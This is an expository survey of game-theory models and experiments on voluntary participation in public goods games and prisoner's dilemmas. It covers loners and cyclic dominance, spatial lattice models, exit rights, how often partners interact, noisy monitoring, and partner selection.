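As with random absence, players choose a strategy before they know who else will take part, and a player who turns up alone receives σ. Players cannot recognise defectors, and they need no memory because every game is a one-off. But the share of absentees, z, now rises and falls with the payoff for staying out.

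### How each strategy makes room for the next

In a large well-mixed population with five invitations per game, r = 3 and σ = 1, defectors spread when nearly everyone cooperates, because groups are full and a player loses 0.4 by contributing. When nearly everyone defects, participants earn almost nothing while loners earn 1, so loners spread. Once nearly everyone stays out, the few games that take place are mostly between two people. Contributing is profitable in a pair, and two cooperators earn 2 each, twice what a loner earns. Cooperators can then spread again, which brings back the large groups in which defectors do well.

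The strategies therefore beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. To see how a mixed population moves, let h be the share of participants who cooperate, and let A(z) be the advantage of cooperating over defecting, which depends only on how many people stay out. Hauert and colleagues reduce the replicator equations to

dh/dt = h(1 − h) A(z)

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)) [σ − h(r − 1)].

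Cooperators gain on defectors when A(z) is positive, which in this example means when more than 46 percent of the population stays out. People leave the game when h is below σ/(r − 1), here one half, and join it when h is above that. One cycle of these equations passes through the following states:

| Loners | Cooperators | Defectors | Average payoff | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.0 | Defectors are gaining on cooperators, and people start to leave |
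| 46% | 16% | 38% | 0.8 | People keep leaving, and cooperators start to gain on defectors |
| 74% | 13% | 13% | 1.0 | Cooperators are still gaining, and people start to join |
| 46% | 38% | 16% | 1.2 | People keep joining, and defectors start to gain on cooperators |

The population then returns to the first row.

Hauert and colleagues prove that every mixed population cycles in this way when r is greater than 2, unless it starts exactly at the equilibrium. Each cycle returns to its starting point, and a population that starts further from the equilibrium makes wider swings. Their calculations suggest that populations with very wide swings spend most of their time with nearly everyone staying out. Few games take place at those times, so payoffs hardly differ and strategies change slowly.

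When r is 2 or less, A(z) is never positive and defectors always increase relative to cooperators. With r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, people join the game only while more than 62.5 percent of participants cooperate. A few cooperators among loners can start a brief burst of participation, but defectors soon spread and everyone leaves. Another burst requires a chance event that brings in new cooperators.

The closed cycles depend on the replicator equation. If players instead switch to whatever strategy is currently best, the swings shrink and the population settles at the equilibrium. If they copy anyone who earned more, however small the difference, a simulated population of 5,000 keeps oscillating. In the model of Bousseyroux and colleagues, members of two populations play together but imitate only within their own population. There, the starting share of each strategy determines whether the swings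 die away, repeat, or widen until each strategy in turn almost takes over.

### Why nobody ends up better off

Under the replicator equation, the loners' share grows at the rate σ − P̄, where P̄ is the population's average payoff. Their share returns to its starting value over a full cycle, so the growth rate averages zero and P̄ averages σ. The shares of cooperators and defectors also return to where they began, so Hauert and colleagues find that every strategy earns σ on average.

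The main limitation of volunteering as a remedy is that, in the long run, players "do no better than if the public goods option had never existed" (Hauert et al., 2002). In the compulsory game with five players and r = 3, everyone ends up defecting and earning nothing. Volunteering raises the long-run average payoff from 0 to 1, but every player could have earned that 1 by staying out.

Random absence can produce better outcomes than voluntary participation. If half of all players miss each round by chance and receive the same income of 1 when absent, cooperation takes over and the average payoff settles at about 1.47. Players cannot respond to this higher payoff by attending more often. When attendance is voluntary, people join whenever the game pays more than staying out, and groups grow until defectors do well again.

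A more productive public good does not help either. The equilibrium for five invitations and σ = 1 changes with r as follows:

| Multiplication factor r | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors | Average payoff | Payoff if everyone cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 83% | 14% | 3% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 66% | 23% | 11% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 46% | 27% | 27% | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 20% | 27% | 53% | 1 | 3 |
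| 4.5 | 10% | 26% | 64% | 1 | 3.5 |

As r rises from 3 to 4.5, defectors replace loners and the share of cooperators hardly changes. A higher r makes the game worth joining even with more defectors in it. The cooperators' average share among participants is σ/(r − 1), so it falls as r rises. Hauert and colleagues conclude that raising the loner's income, σ, or inviting fewer people promotes cooperation. Raising σ also raises what everyone earns, but only because staying out pays more.

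### When one strategy dies out

In an infinite population no strategy ever disappears completely. In a finite one, chance can remove the last loner or the last cooperator.

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) considers what happens when a single player adopts a new strategy. A single defector always takes over a population of cooperators, and a single loner always takes over a population of defectors. A single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with and earns the same as they do, so she is as likely to disappear as to be copied. If a loner copies her, the two cooperators can play together and earn more than the remaining loners. Cooperation therefore has a one-half chance of taking over.

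If new strategies appear rarely and are all equally likely, such a population spends about half its time with only loners, a quarter with only cooperators and a quarter with only defectors. Its average payoff is σ/2 + (r − 1)/4. With σ = 1, this is 0.8 at r = 2.2, 1 at r = 3 and 1.25 at r = 4. Small populations can thus earn somewhat more or less than the loner's income, and a more productive public good does raise their earnings.

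If no new strategies appear, a finite population eventually ends up with a single strategy and stays there. Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups in the Optional Public Goods Game*, simulated finite populations with σ = 1, in which players imitate each other by the Fermi rule. With 10,000 players, groups of five and little noise (K = 0.1), the three strategies coexist in nearly constant shares at r = 2.5 and go through large cycles at r = 3.5. With more noise (K = 1), three runs at r = 3.5 cycled and then ended with only defectors, and with no loners left to imitate, the game was in effect compulsory.

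Group size and r together determine which strategy is likely to win. With K = 1 and 8,192 players, the results were these:

| Players invited | r up to 2 | r from 2 to about 2.5 | r from about 2.5 to group size | r above group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Loners | – | – | Cooperators |
| 4 | Loners | Most often cooperators | Most often defectors | Cooperators |
| 8 or 16 | Loners | Most often cooperators | Any of the three | Cooperators |

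When r exceeds the group size, there is no dilemma left. Just above r = 2, cooperation is only slightly more profitable than staying out, yet cooperators win more often than at higher r. With groups of four and r near 2.5, about half of the runs had not ended after 100,000 steps.

Larger populations keep all three strategies for longer. With groups of eight, increasing the population from 1,024 to 4,096 players increased the longest average survival time about tenfold. Stock and colleagues conclude that loners are necessary for the cycles but not sufficient. The value of r must also be in the right range, groups must be much smaller than the population, and group membership must change from game to game.

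Volunteering can therefore fail to prevent a collapse into defection in a small population. It reliably prevents this only if some people always stay out, or if players occasionally try staying out without having seen anyone else do it.

### Loners on a lattice

Whether cooperation survives depends heavily on whether players have fixed neighbours. In a 2002 model by Hauert and colleagues, players occupy a square lattice, and each site is the centre of a game with its eight nearest neighbours. With σ = 1, cooperators survive compulsory play only if r is above about 3.90. If play is optional, they survive whenever r is above 2, the value at which a group of cooperators starts to earn more than loners.

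A typical patch of the lattice has cooperators in the middle, defectors around them and loners outside. Defectors spread into the cooperators' area, but then have nobody left to exploit, and loners replace them from behind. Occasionally, some cooperators break through the ring of defectors and spread quickly among the loners. This creates waves that travel across the lattice. Places go through the whole cycle at different times, so the overall share of each strategy can stay fairly steady.

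The size of the effect depends on the details of the model. In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, each player has four neighbours and her payoff comes from a single group of five:

| Lattice model, σ = 1 | Compulsory: cooperators survive above | Optional: cooperators survive above | Optional: loners disappear above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauert and colleagues, eight neighbours | r ≈ 3.90 | r = 2 | r ≈ 4.17 |
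| *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, four neighbours | r ≈ 4.53 | r = 2 | r ≈ 4.60 |

In both models, loners help most at values of r where cooperators could not survive without them. At high r, cooperators protect themselves by forming clusters, and loners die out because too few defectors remain for them to replace. Hauert describes this as a voluntary return to compulsory interactions. In a version with eight neighbours and randomly formed groups of five, loners die out at about r = 3.01, and above r = 3.68 cooperators eliminate the defectors too.

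Hauert and colleagues found that at low r, the average payoff on the lattice falls below the loner's payoff, σ, even when cooperation survives, so the population would be better off without the game. At r = 2.2, a member of a fully cooperating group earns only 1.2, and participants average less than a loner if more than about 17 percent of them defect. Good and bad periods cancel out exactly in a well-mixed population, but on a lattice the losses can outweigh the gains.

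### Games for two

In a well-mixed population, loners help cooperators mainly by making the group that plays smaller, which they cannot do in a two-player game. Szabó and Hauert confirm this for a prisoner's dilemma, using replicator-like equations for the Fermi rule. They find that everyone eventually stays out, whatever the starting shares of the strategies.

On a square lattice, by contrast, cooperators, defectors and loners can all survive in the same game. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and a defector earns b from a cooperator. If either player is a loner, both get σ = 0.3. All other payoffs are zero. When b is below about 1.03, cooperators and defectors coexist and loners die out. Above that, the three strategies replace one another locally, as they do in the group game.

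A larger temptation to defect then leads to fewer defectors. As b rises, defectors replace cooperators more easily, but this also gives loners more defectors to replace, and loners end up gaining the most. The average payoff stays above σ, so in this case people do benefit from having the game. The conditions are favorable, since the payoff for mutual cooperation is more than three times the payoff for staying out.

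Fixed neighbours alone do not guarantee that cooperation survives. Szabó and Hauert also tried random networks on which everyone still has four neighbours. The cycles become synchronised across such a network, and above b ≈ 1.49 the whole population oscillates. The swings grow with b until they can wipe out a strategy. At b = 1.8, with a million players, about 87 percent of runs ended with only loners and 13 percent with only defectors.

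Even in a well-mixed population, random changes of strategy can keep cooperation in two-player games from disappearing for good. *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2014) compares how common cooperators and defectors are over a very long time when players occasionally make such changes. The model includes n ways of staying out, all with the same income, which is equivalent to making random switches to staying out n times as likely as switches in the opposite direction.

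For the donation game in a large population with very weak selection, their condition for cooperators to outnumber defectors works out as

b/c > 1 + 4/n.

For cooperators to outnumber defectors in such a population, the benefit of cooperating must be more than five times the cost if there is one way of staying out, more than three times with two ways, and more than twice with four. If nobody can stay out, cooperators never outnumber defectors. When players leave the game more often, cooperators get more chances to restart it. On a ring where neighbours compete to fill vacancies, one way of staying out lowers the required benefit-to-cost ratio from 2 to about 1.57. But these results compare cooperators only with defectors, so cooperators can outnumber defectors while most of the population stays out.

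Players who give up some payoff to learn their partner's strategy can take the loners' place in such a cycle, as *A novel route to cyclic dominance in voluntary social dilemmas* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows in a lattice model.

### Leaving the partner with nothing

When a loner opts out of the two-player game, she and her partner receive the same small income. In reality, someone who walks away may leave the other person with nothing, as when a researcher abandons a joint project for an easier one and her colleague is left without a result. Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, call players who do this exiters. An exiter receives a payoff ε whomever she meets, and her partner gets zero.

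An exiter's income is therefore equivalent to a fee for showing up, whereas a loner's is equivalent to a fee per game. As with a fee for showing up, a few cooperators in a well-mixed population cannot restart the game. If two cooperators earn 1 each, as in the model of Shen and colleagues, cooperators do better than exiters only when their share of the population is above ε. One-shot games in such a population end with nobody playing, however small ε is.

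On a square lattice, the difference matters much less. Exiters, cooperators and defectors replace one another in the same order and usually coexist when ε is positive but below about 0.5. At a slightly higher ε, exiters eliminate the defectors and a few surviving cooperators then take over, but above about 0.52 exiters eliminate the cooperators too. Shen and colleagues conclude that the income loners give their partners is practically irrelevant to these cycles. Their conclusion does not extend to a well-mixed population, where that income determines whether a handful of cooperators can restart the game.

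Network structure can also cancel the benefit of a better exit option. On random networks with b = 1.4 and ε between about 0.30 and 0.35, the population swings so widely that exiters can die out, and then defectors take over. On networks with large hubs, the hubs tend to cooperate while players with few neighbours switch between defecting and exiting.

Shen and colleagues were inspired by an explanation of the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1990 that when farmers lost the right to leave their collectives, they also lost a way to discourage free riding. Other economists have disputed this. The one-shot model in a well-mixed population gives Lin's account little support, because free exit leads everyone to leave. Exit does help in versions where players also meet repeatedly or know one another's reputation, which is closer to village life.

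### What people did when they could stay out

In *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) tested the cycle on 280 first-year biology students in 20 groups of 14. Each group played 57 rounds anonymously. In every round, a computer picked six of the 14. Each of the six could take €1.25 and stay out, or join the game and then decide whether to contribute €1.25. Those who joined did not know how many others had joined, and they split 3.6 times the total contributions equally. In the model's notation, N = 6, r = 3.6 and σ = 1.

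*Human Cooperative Behavior*, a doctoral thesis (Semmann, 2003), describes the full procedure. For the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented decisions. Six groups saw mostly loners, eight saw mostly cooperators and six saw mostly defectors. The model predicts that people will then cooperate after seeing loners, defect after seeing cooperators and stay out after seeing defectors.

In round eight, the predicted strategy was the most common after each of the three openings. Over the next 50 rounds, when the screen showed real decisions, the most common strategy also changed in the predicted order significantly more often than in the opposite order. The opening rounds are especially strong evidence because the experimenters controlled which strategy appeared to be the most common, instead of waiting for a pattern to emerge.

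The shares then became fairly stable. Over the last 30 rounds, about 32 percent of choices were to stay out, 30 percent to cooperate and 38 percent to defect. The thesis compares the results with the model's predictions:

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Share who stayed out | At least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among participants | 38% | 43% |
| Defector's average earnings | €1.25 | €1.46 |
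| Cooperator's average earnings | €1.25 | €1.32 |

The cooperators' earnings did not differ significantly from the prediction, but the defectors' did. Semmann suggests that defectors profited because they were rarer than predicted. The number of loners also helps to explain why defectors earned more than cooperators. With 33 percent of players absent, groups are still too large for contributing to be profitable. The group-size formula predicts that defectors earn about €0.14 more than cooperators, which matches the observed difference.

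Across all three strategies, the students averaged roughly €1.35 per round, about 8 percent more than a loner earned. This was slightly more than the model allows, but far less than the €3.25 each would have earned in groups where everyone contributed.

The experiment had no control groups with compulsory play. Instead, Semmann compares the level of cooperation with that in earlier public goods experiments, where contributions usually fall close to zero after several rounds. The results are good evidence that people respond to one another in the predicted order, but they do not measure how much the option to stay out increased cooperation.

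Few experiments have examined voluntary participation, as Pancotto and colleagues point out, and their results are mixed. In *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game*, contributions recovered from their usual decline only when staying out paid enough, which fits the model's prediction that a higher σ favours cooperation. Shen and colleagues discuss another experiment in which exit mainly replaced defection. Cooperation became more common among those who played but less common overall, because so many people left.

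In *The effect of voluntary participation on cooperation*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2017) tested optional entry and the threat of leaving separately in a one-shot, two-player public goods game. The threat of leaving increased contributions, but they found no evidence that optional entry did. A loner's decision resembles optional entry because she makes it before anyone has played. In a two-player game, her absence cannot shrink the group to a size that favours contributors.

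## When meeting the same partner often helps, and when it does not

The argument against constant play assumes that nobody holds the past against a former partner. People who deal with each other repeatedly usually do, which leads to the opposite advice. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod recommends that people who want cooperation "make the interactions more frequent" (quoted in Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, 2012). The next meeting then comes sooner, so it has more influence on what people do now.

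### How future meetings protect cooperation

Suppose the same two people play the donation game repeatedly, and after each round they play again with probability δ. Both cooperate until one defects, and after that neither cooperates again. Economists call this strategy the grim trigger.

Counting the current round, the players can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds. If both keep cooperating, each earns (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets b now and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

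(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, or δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round must be at least one third. A defector saves the cost of 1, as in a well-mixed population, but here she also loses all future gains from this partner.

Longer gaps between meetings lower δ, because the relationship has more time to end. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of ending each month:

| Time between meetings | A week | A month | Six months | A year |
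|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another meeting, δ | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Gained now by defecting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected future loss from defecting | 81 | 18 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Retaliation can sustain cooperation if the two meet at least every ten months or so. Impatience also lowers δ when meetings are far apart, because impatient people care less about distant payoffs. Only the ratio of c to b matters, so two people can also make cooperation safer by splitting one large yearly exchange into twelve small monthly ones.

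Meeting the condition makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither has a reason to change, however high δ is. According to what economists call the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, constant defection and a wide range of patterns in between. Experiments are needed to find out whether people actually cooperate.

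### Fixed partners and strangers

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, compared people who kept the same partner with people who changed partners every round. Their subjects, students at the University of Pittsburgh, each earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 cents and the other earned nothing. This is a donation game with b = 20 and c = 10, with 10 cents added to each player's payoff every round. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9, well above the 0.5 needed for the threat of permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation.

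Cooperation was still possible in theory when partners changed. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that strangers can sustain it if anyone who has met a defector defects against everyone from then on. Defection then spreads through the group and eventually reaches the person who started it, and this prospect may be enough to deter people from defecting first. Duffy and Ochs checked that, with their payoffs, this threat could support full cooperation in groups of up to 30.

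In practice it did not. In groups of 14, people cooperated this often:

| | Same partner throughout a game | New random partner every round |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the first game | 48.2% | 42.9% |
| First half of the session | 46.2% | 10.5% |
| Second half of the session | 63.4% | 4.5% |
| All rounds | 54.9% | 7.5% |

Everyone played in every round in both versions, and sessions lasted about 100 rounds on average. Under this constant play, cooperation rose with fixed partners and nearly disappeared with changing ones. Including a $5 attendance fee, subjects earned an average of $18.64 with fixed partners and $14.86 with changing ones.

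The difference did not come from the kind of people in each group. When Duffy and Ochs switched groups from fixed to random partners halfway through a session, cooperation collapsed at once, and it rose at once when they switched groups the other way. Many subjects with changing partners would also have liked to cooperate. In three further sessions, between half and four fifths of the subjects said they would cooperate in a single game if enough of the 13 others did, typically about 8.

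Telling subjects what their new partner had done in the previous round did not significantly raise cooperation. Cooperation stayed below 20 percent on average, far lower than with fixed partners.

Even fixed partners cooperated in only 55 percent of choices, although δ was far above the threshold. A few people defected nearly all the time, and their partners soon stopped cooperating with them. The experiment compares only two extremes, so it does not show how cooperation changes as the gap between meetings shortens.

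### Almost continuous play

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) varied how quickly players could respond to each other while keeping the game's length and possible payoffs the same. Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played a series of 60-second prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new random partner. Over a full game, mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, and cooperating with someone who always defected earned nothing. The two payoffs for defecting varied.

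In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and immediately saw what their partner was doing. In another version, the minute consisted of eight rounds, and in a third, players made a single decision. After 12 practice games, the median share of the time in which both players cooperated was as follows:

| Payoff from defecting against a cooperator | Payoff if both defect | Continuous | Eight rounds | One decision |
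|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In the continuous game, players typically responded to a defection within 0.62 seconds, or about 1 percent of the game. With payoffs of 18 and 4, a defector gains only 0.08 points before her partner responds, and after that both earn at a rate of 4 instead of 10. In the eight-round game, she gains one point before her partner can respond. Quick responses also reduce what a player loses by offering cooperation, because she can withdraw the offer at once if her partner ignores it. Of the pairs that did not start out cooperating, 95 percent cooperated at some point, and half took less than three seconds to do so.

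In the experiment, most pairs in the continuous game cooperated until the last few seconds, which is surprising because everyone knew when the game would end. Nobody can retaliate after the last moment, so both players should defect then. If both expect this, they have no reason to cooperate just before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier moment, back to the start.

Friedman and Oprea explain this by how little a player loses by waiting. Let τ be the time it takes to respond, as a share of the game's length. With payoffs of 18 and 4, a player who never defects first loses at most 12τ points compared with choosing the perfect moment to defect, which is 0.12 points in the continuous game and 1.5 points with eight rounds. People who don't mind losing about a tenth of a point can therefore cooperate almost to the end of the continuous game. With some further assumptions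 about when players defect, they predict a median cooperation rate of about 1 − 4.24τ, which is 47 percent for eight rounds and zero for four or fewer.

They tested this in new sessions with 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 rounds per minute. Cooperation never got started with two or four rounds, and with 60 it approached the level seen in continuous play. This strongly supports Axelrod's reasoning, at least where players can see exactly what their partners do.

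### When players see only noisy signals

A business partner may not know whether a bad month is due to the other partner's laziness or to bad luck. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, show that this uncertainty can reverse the effect of frequent moves. If players observe each other's actions perfectly, becoming more patient, changing actions more often and receiving information sooner all make cooperation easier to sustain in the same way. If they observe them imperfectly, more patience still helps, but when players are already patient, more frequent moves and faster reports make cooperation harder to sustain.

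In the game that Bigoni and colleagues use in their experiment, two firms each supply either 3 or 4 units of the same product. Each firm expects a profit of 2 per period if both supply 3, and nothing if both supply 4. If only one supplies 4, it expects a profit of 4 and the other expects a loss of 1. The firms therefore cooperate by supplying 3, though at their customers' expense.

Neither firm sees what the other supplies, only the price, which averages 6 if both cooperate and 5 if one cheats, but varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.3. To deter cheating, they stop cooperating for good if the price falls below a cutoff. Let β be the chance that the price falls below the cutoff when one firm cheats, and α the chance that it does when both cooperate.

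Suppose that the firms can change their output only every Δ periods and judge each other by the average price over that time. Per period of the current block, continued cooperation is worth V = 2/(1 − δ(1 − α)), since it lasts only while the game continues and no false alarm occurs. Cheating gains 2 and costs δ(β − α)V, so cooperation can last if

β − 2α ≥ 1/δ − 1.

If the firms could see each other's output, β would be 1 and α would be 0, and any δ of at least one half would be enough. With noisy prices, δ = exp(−0.1Δ) and the best possible cutoff, the numbers are:

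| Periods between moves, Δ | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another move, δ | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Cheating triggers punishment, β | 5% | 30% | 46% | 56% |
| Bad luck triggers punishment, α | 2% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| β − 2α | 0.8% | 10.4% | 22.5% | 32.3% |
| Required | 2.5% | 10.5% | 22.1% | 35.0% |
| Can cooperation last? | No | No | Yes | No |

At Δ = 3, a cheating firm profits for too long before the other can respond. At Δ = 1/4, a firm can respond quickly, but it learns very little about what the other firm did from the average price over such a short time, so the firms must either tolerate most cheating or keep punishing each other by mistake.

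*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) explains why firms that move often cannot sustain collusion by judging each other only after several periods. A firm that sees a high price early in the review period knows that punishment has become unlikely, so it can cheat for the rest of the review period. Each firm also expects the other to help bring the price back up after a low one, which makes early cheating more attractive.

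Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that cooperation between two such firms becomes impossible as the time between moves shrinks towards zero. Their result requires noisy information to arrive continuously and depend only on total supply, so that it cannot reveal which firm cheated. If information comes as occasional separate events that are more likely after cheating, some cooperation can survive even with very frequent moves.

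Real cartels have found ways around the problem. Producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to cooperate by setting a target price. When the price fell, they accused one another but could not establish who was responsible. They then had their trade association collect each company's sales every month, and any company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The sales figures gave them better information because they covered a longer period and identified the cheater.

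Laboratory evidence is weaker. Bigoni and colleagues had 96 participants at Tilburg University play this game seven times, each time with a new partner, and let them change output every one, two or three periods. Overall cooperation was 25, 25 and 21 percent, with no significant differences. At first people cooperated most when they could change output every period, as Axelrod would expect. With experience, cooperation fell significantly when they could change it every period or every three periods, but not every two. Even in the later games, the difference between one and two periods was not significant, which is not very surprising because at Δ = 1 the condition for cooperation fails by only a tenth of a percentage point.

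The published version of the study, *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion* (2019), also includes players who could communicate. They cooperated more than players who could not, and significantly more often at the intermediate speed than at the other two. Without communication, cooperation was low and not significantly related to speed. The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that cooperation peaks at an intermediate speed, but mainly among people who can first agree on what to do. They do not show the large benefit from speed that Friedman and Oprea found when players could see each other's actions.

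### Recognising, seeing and responding

Frequent meetings protect cooperators if partners recognise each other, can see what the other did, and can respond by retaliating or, in some games, by leaving. The argument that constant play exposes cooperators to exploitation holds only if at least one of these conditions fails.

On a lattice, for example, the same neighbours meet in every round, but these repeated meetings don't protect cooperators, who cooperate whatever their neighbours did before. In a public goods game, players can respond to a defector, but they can't limit the response to that player. With five players and r = 3, someone who withholds her unit to punish a defector reduces the payoff of each of the other four by 0.6, including any who contributed. If players see only the size of the pool, they may also mistake her punishment for another defection, much as the firms can misread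 a low price.

Population size matters too. Suppose again that players pair off at random and that each is active with probability p, but that there are only N of them. They recognise former partners and never again cooperate with anyone who has defected against them. Any two players meet in a given round with probability p²/(N − 1), so a defector can expect [p²/(N − 1)] × δ/(1 − δ) further meetings with the same partner. Cooperation can last if

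(b − c) × [p²/(N − 1)] × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the condition becomes 18p² ≥ N − 1. In a group of ten, retaliation can sustain cooperation only if players attend at least 71 percent of the time, so constant play helps cooperators. In a population of 1,000, even full attendance is not enough, because former partners rarely meet again.

Small groups don't help if players can't tell who they are playing. Duffy and Ochs also ran sessions with random partners in groups of six, where any two people met about once every five rounds. Given the payoffs, that would have been often enough for this kind of retaliation to work. But the players were anonymous, and they cooperated no more than people in groups of 14.

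## Refusing selectively: information, bad experience and leaving a partner

Players can retaliate against a defector by withholding cooperation when they meet again. If participation is optional, they can also refuse to play with her. Loners refuse everyone, including cooperators, while players who refuse selectively give up only their games with defectors.

Suppose that half of a large population cooperates, and that everyone has 100 chances to play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1:

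| | Cooperator's games with cooperators | Cooperator's games with defectors | Cooperator's total | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always plays | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Half of all games fall through at random | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Cooperators refuse four out of five defectors | 50 | 10 | 90 | 30 |

Random absence leaves defectors with three times the cooperators' payoff, while selective refusal gives cooperators the higher payoff. But selective refusal initially lowers the average payoff from 100 to 60, because each refused game would have given a defector 3 and taken only 1 from a cooperator. It makes the population better off only if cooperators then spread.

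When cooperators are rarer, they must refuse a larger share of defectors to break even. That share is 83 percent if cooperators make up a tenth of the population, but just over a third if nearly everyone cooperates.

### When players sometimes know whom they face

Priklopil, Chatterjee and Nowak (2017), in *Suspiciousness and the option not to interact facilitates trustful cooperation*, model players who meet at random in a large population and only sometimes know their partner's type. A player who knows it accepts the game only if she expects a higher payoff from playing than from staying out. A player who doesn't know it accepts if she is trustful and refuses if she is suspicious. The game takes place only if both accept.

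In the donation game, suppose that players who don't play earn nothing and that everyone knows her partner's type half the time. Defectors accept everyone, since they have nothing to lose. A newcomer then earns the following average payoffs, depending on who makes up the rest of the population:

| Newcomer | Among defectors | Among suspicious cooperators | Among trustful cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
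| Defector | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Suspicious cooperator | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Trustful cooperator | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Among defectors, a trustful cooperator loses money but a suspicious one does not. A few suspicious cooperators will sometimes recognise one another and play, so they earn a little more than the defectors around them. As they become common, most strangers are cooperators, and suspicious cooperators miss good games by refusing to play with them. Trustful cooperators then take over. A defector who arrives at that point earns 1.5 while everyone else earns 2.

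Priklopil and colleagues show that if the chance of knowing a partner's type is greater than c/b, which is one third here, every population containing all three strategies ends up with only trustful cooperators, even if nearly everyone defects at the start. If players know only 20 percent of their partners, a defector among trustful cooperators gets a game four times out of five and averages 2.4. The population then cycles through trustful cooperation, defection and suspicious cooperation.

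Earlier models of reputation had also found that cooperation can resist defectors when this chance exceeds c/b. The new result is that cooperation also gets started when there is almost none at first, because suspicious cooperators can survive among defectors. Loners can too, but in a two-player game they leave a well-mixed population with nobody playing, whereas suspicious cooperators are always ready to play with a cooperator they recognise.

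If players receive an income σ for staying out instead of nothing, the chance of knowing a partner must exceed c/(b − σ), which is 40 percent for σ = 0.5 and 50 percent for σ = 1. The threshold rises with σ because a refused defector loses less when the income is higher. If players earn less by staying out than by mutual defection, defectors have a reason to keep playing with one another, and a few cooperators can no longer displace them. Priklopil and colleagues find that cooperation can still last in this case if players have enough information, but only if there are enough cooperators at the start.

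### What people go by

In this model, players who know a partner's type are always right about it. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell tested whether people can judge each other's type by sight. Groups of 14 students sat in full view of one another and first played five rounds with partners they could not identify. These rounds showed how willing each student was to cooperate. In some later rounds, the students could choose their partners.

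Students tended to choose defectors as partners. Those who had never cooperated in the opening rounds had a 7 percent chance of being picked by nobody in one set of experiments and an 8 percent chance in the other. For the most cooperative students, the chances were 23 and 21 percent. Myagkov and Orbell had expected students to choose no better than at random, and suggest that defectors were better at seeming trustworthy than others were at seeing through them. But only 27 of the 234 students cooperated more than twice in the opening rounds, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

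Even so, people can gain from being free to refuse. In *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, Orbell and Dawes (1993) compared compulsory prisoner's dilemmas with ones that people could decline. When people could decline, total earnings were higher, and people who intended to cooperate did better relative to those who intended to defect. This happened because intending cooperators were more willing to play. They showed no ability to recognise and avoid defectors.

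*Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals* (Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea, 1994) gives the full design of two experiments that make this comparison. Six people sat around a room, and each made one decision about each of the other five. In 18 groups, everyone had to play. In another 18, anyone could opt out of a particular game, and then neither player gained or lost anything. Each participant had already earned $20 by filling in a questionnaire, and could double it or lose it all.

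Mutual cooperation paid each player $2. A lone defector gained between $3 and $5 while her partner lost between $2 and $7, and mutual defection cost each player between $1 and $5. On average, people who could opt out chose to play about two thirds of the time. When they played, they cooperated in 52 to 59 percent of cases, depending on their own sex and their partner's, compared with 42 to 52 percent when play was compulsory.

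Cooperators were more willing to play, which is surprising because they have more to lose. Averaged over the five games, a cooperator paired with a defector loses $4, and the defector gains $4. A cooperator should therefore play only if she sees at least a two-thirds chance that her partner will cooperate, while a defector needs only a one-third chance. If everyone had the same expectations, cooperators should be the first to leave when given the option. *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* (1984) tested this prediction in an earlier experiment, where people could leave a group altogether, and found that cooperators did not leave more often than defectors.

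Orbell and Dawes explain this by projection: people expect others to do what they themselves intend to do. Cooperators therefore expect cooperation and join, while defectors expect defection and stay away. The following example uses the average payoffs from the five games and assumes that half the people intend to cooperate:

| | Everyone must play | Cooperators accept 80% of games, defectors 50% | Cooperators accept all games, defectors 20% |
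|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's average payoff | −$1.00 | −$0.16 | $0.60 |
| Defector's average payoff | $1.00 | $0.55 | $0.36 |
| Average for everyone | $0.00 | $0.20 | $0.48 |

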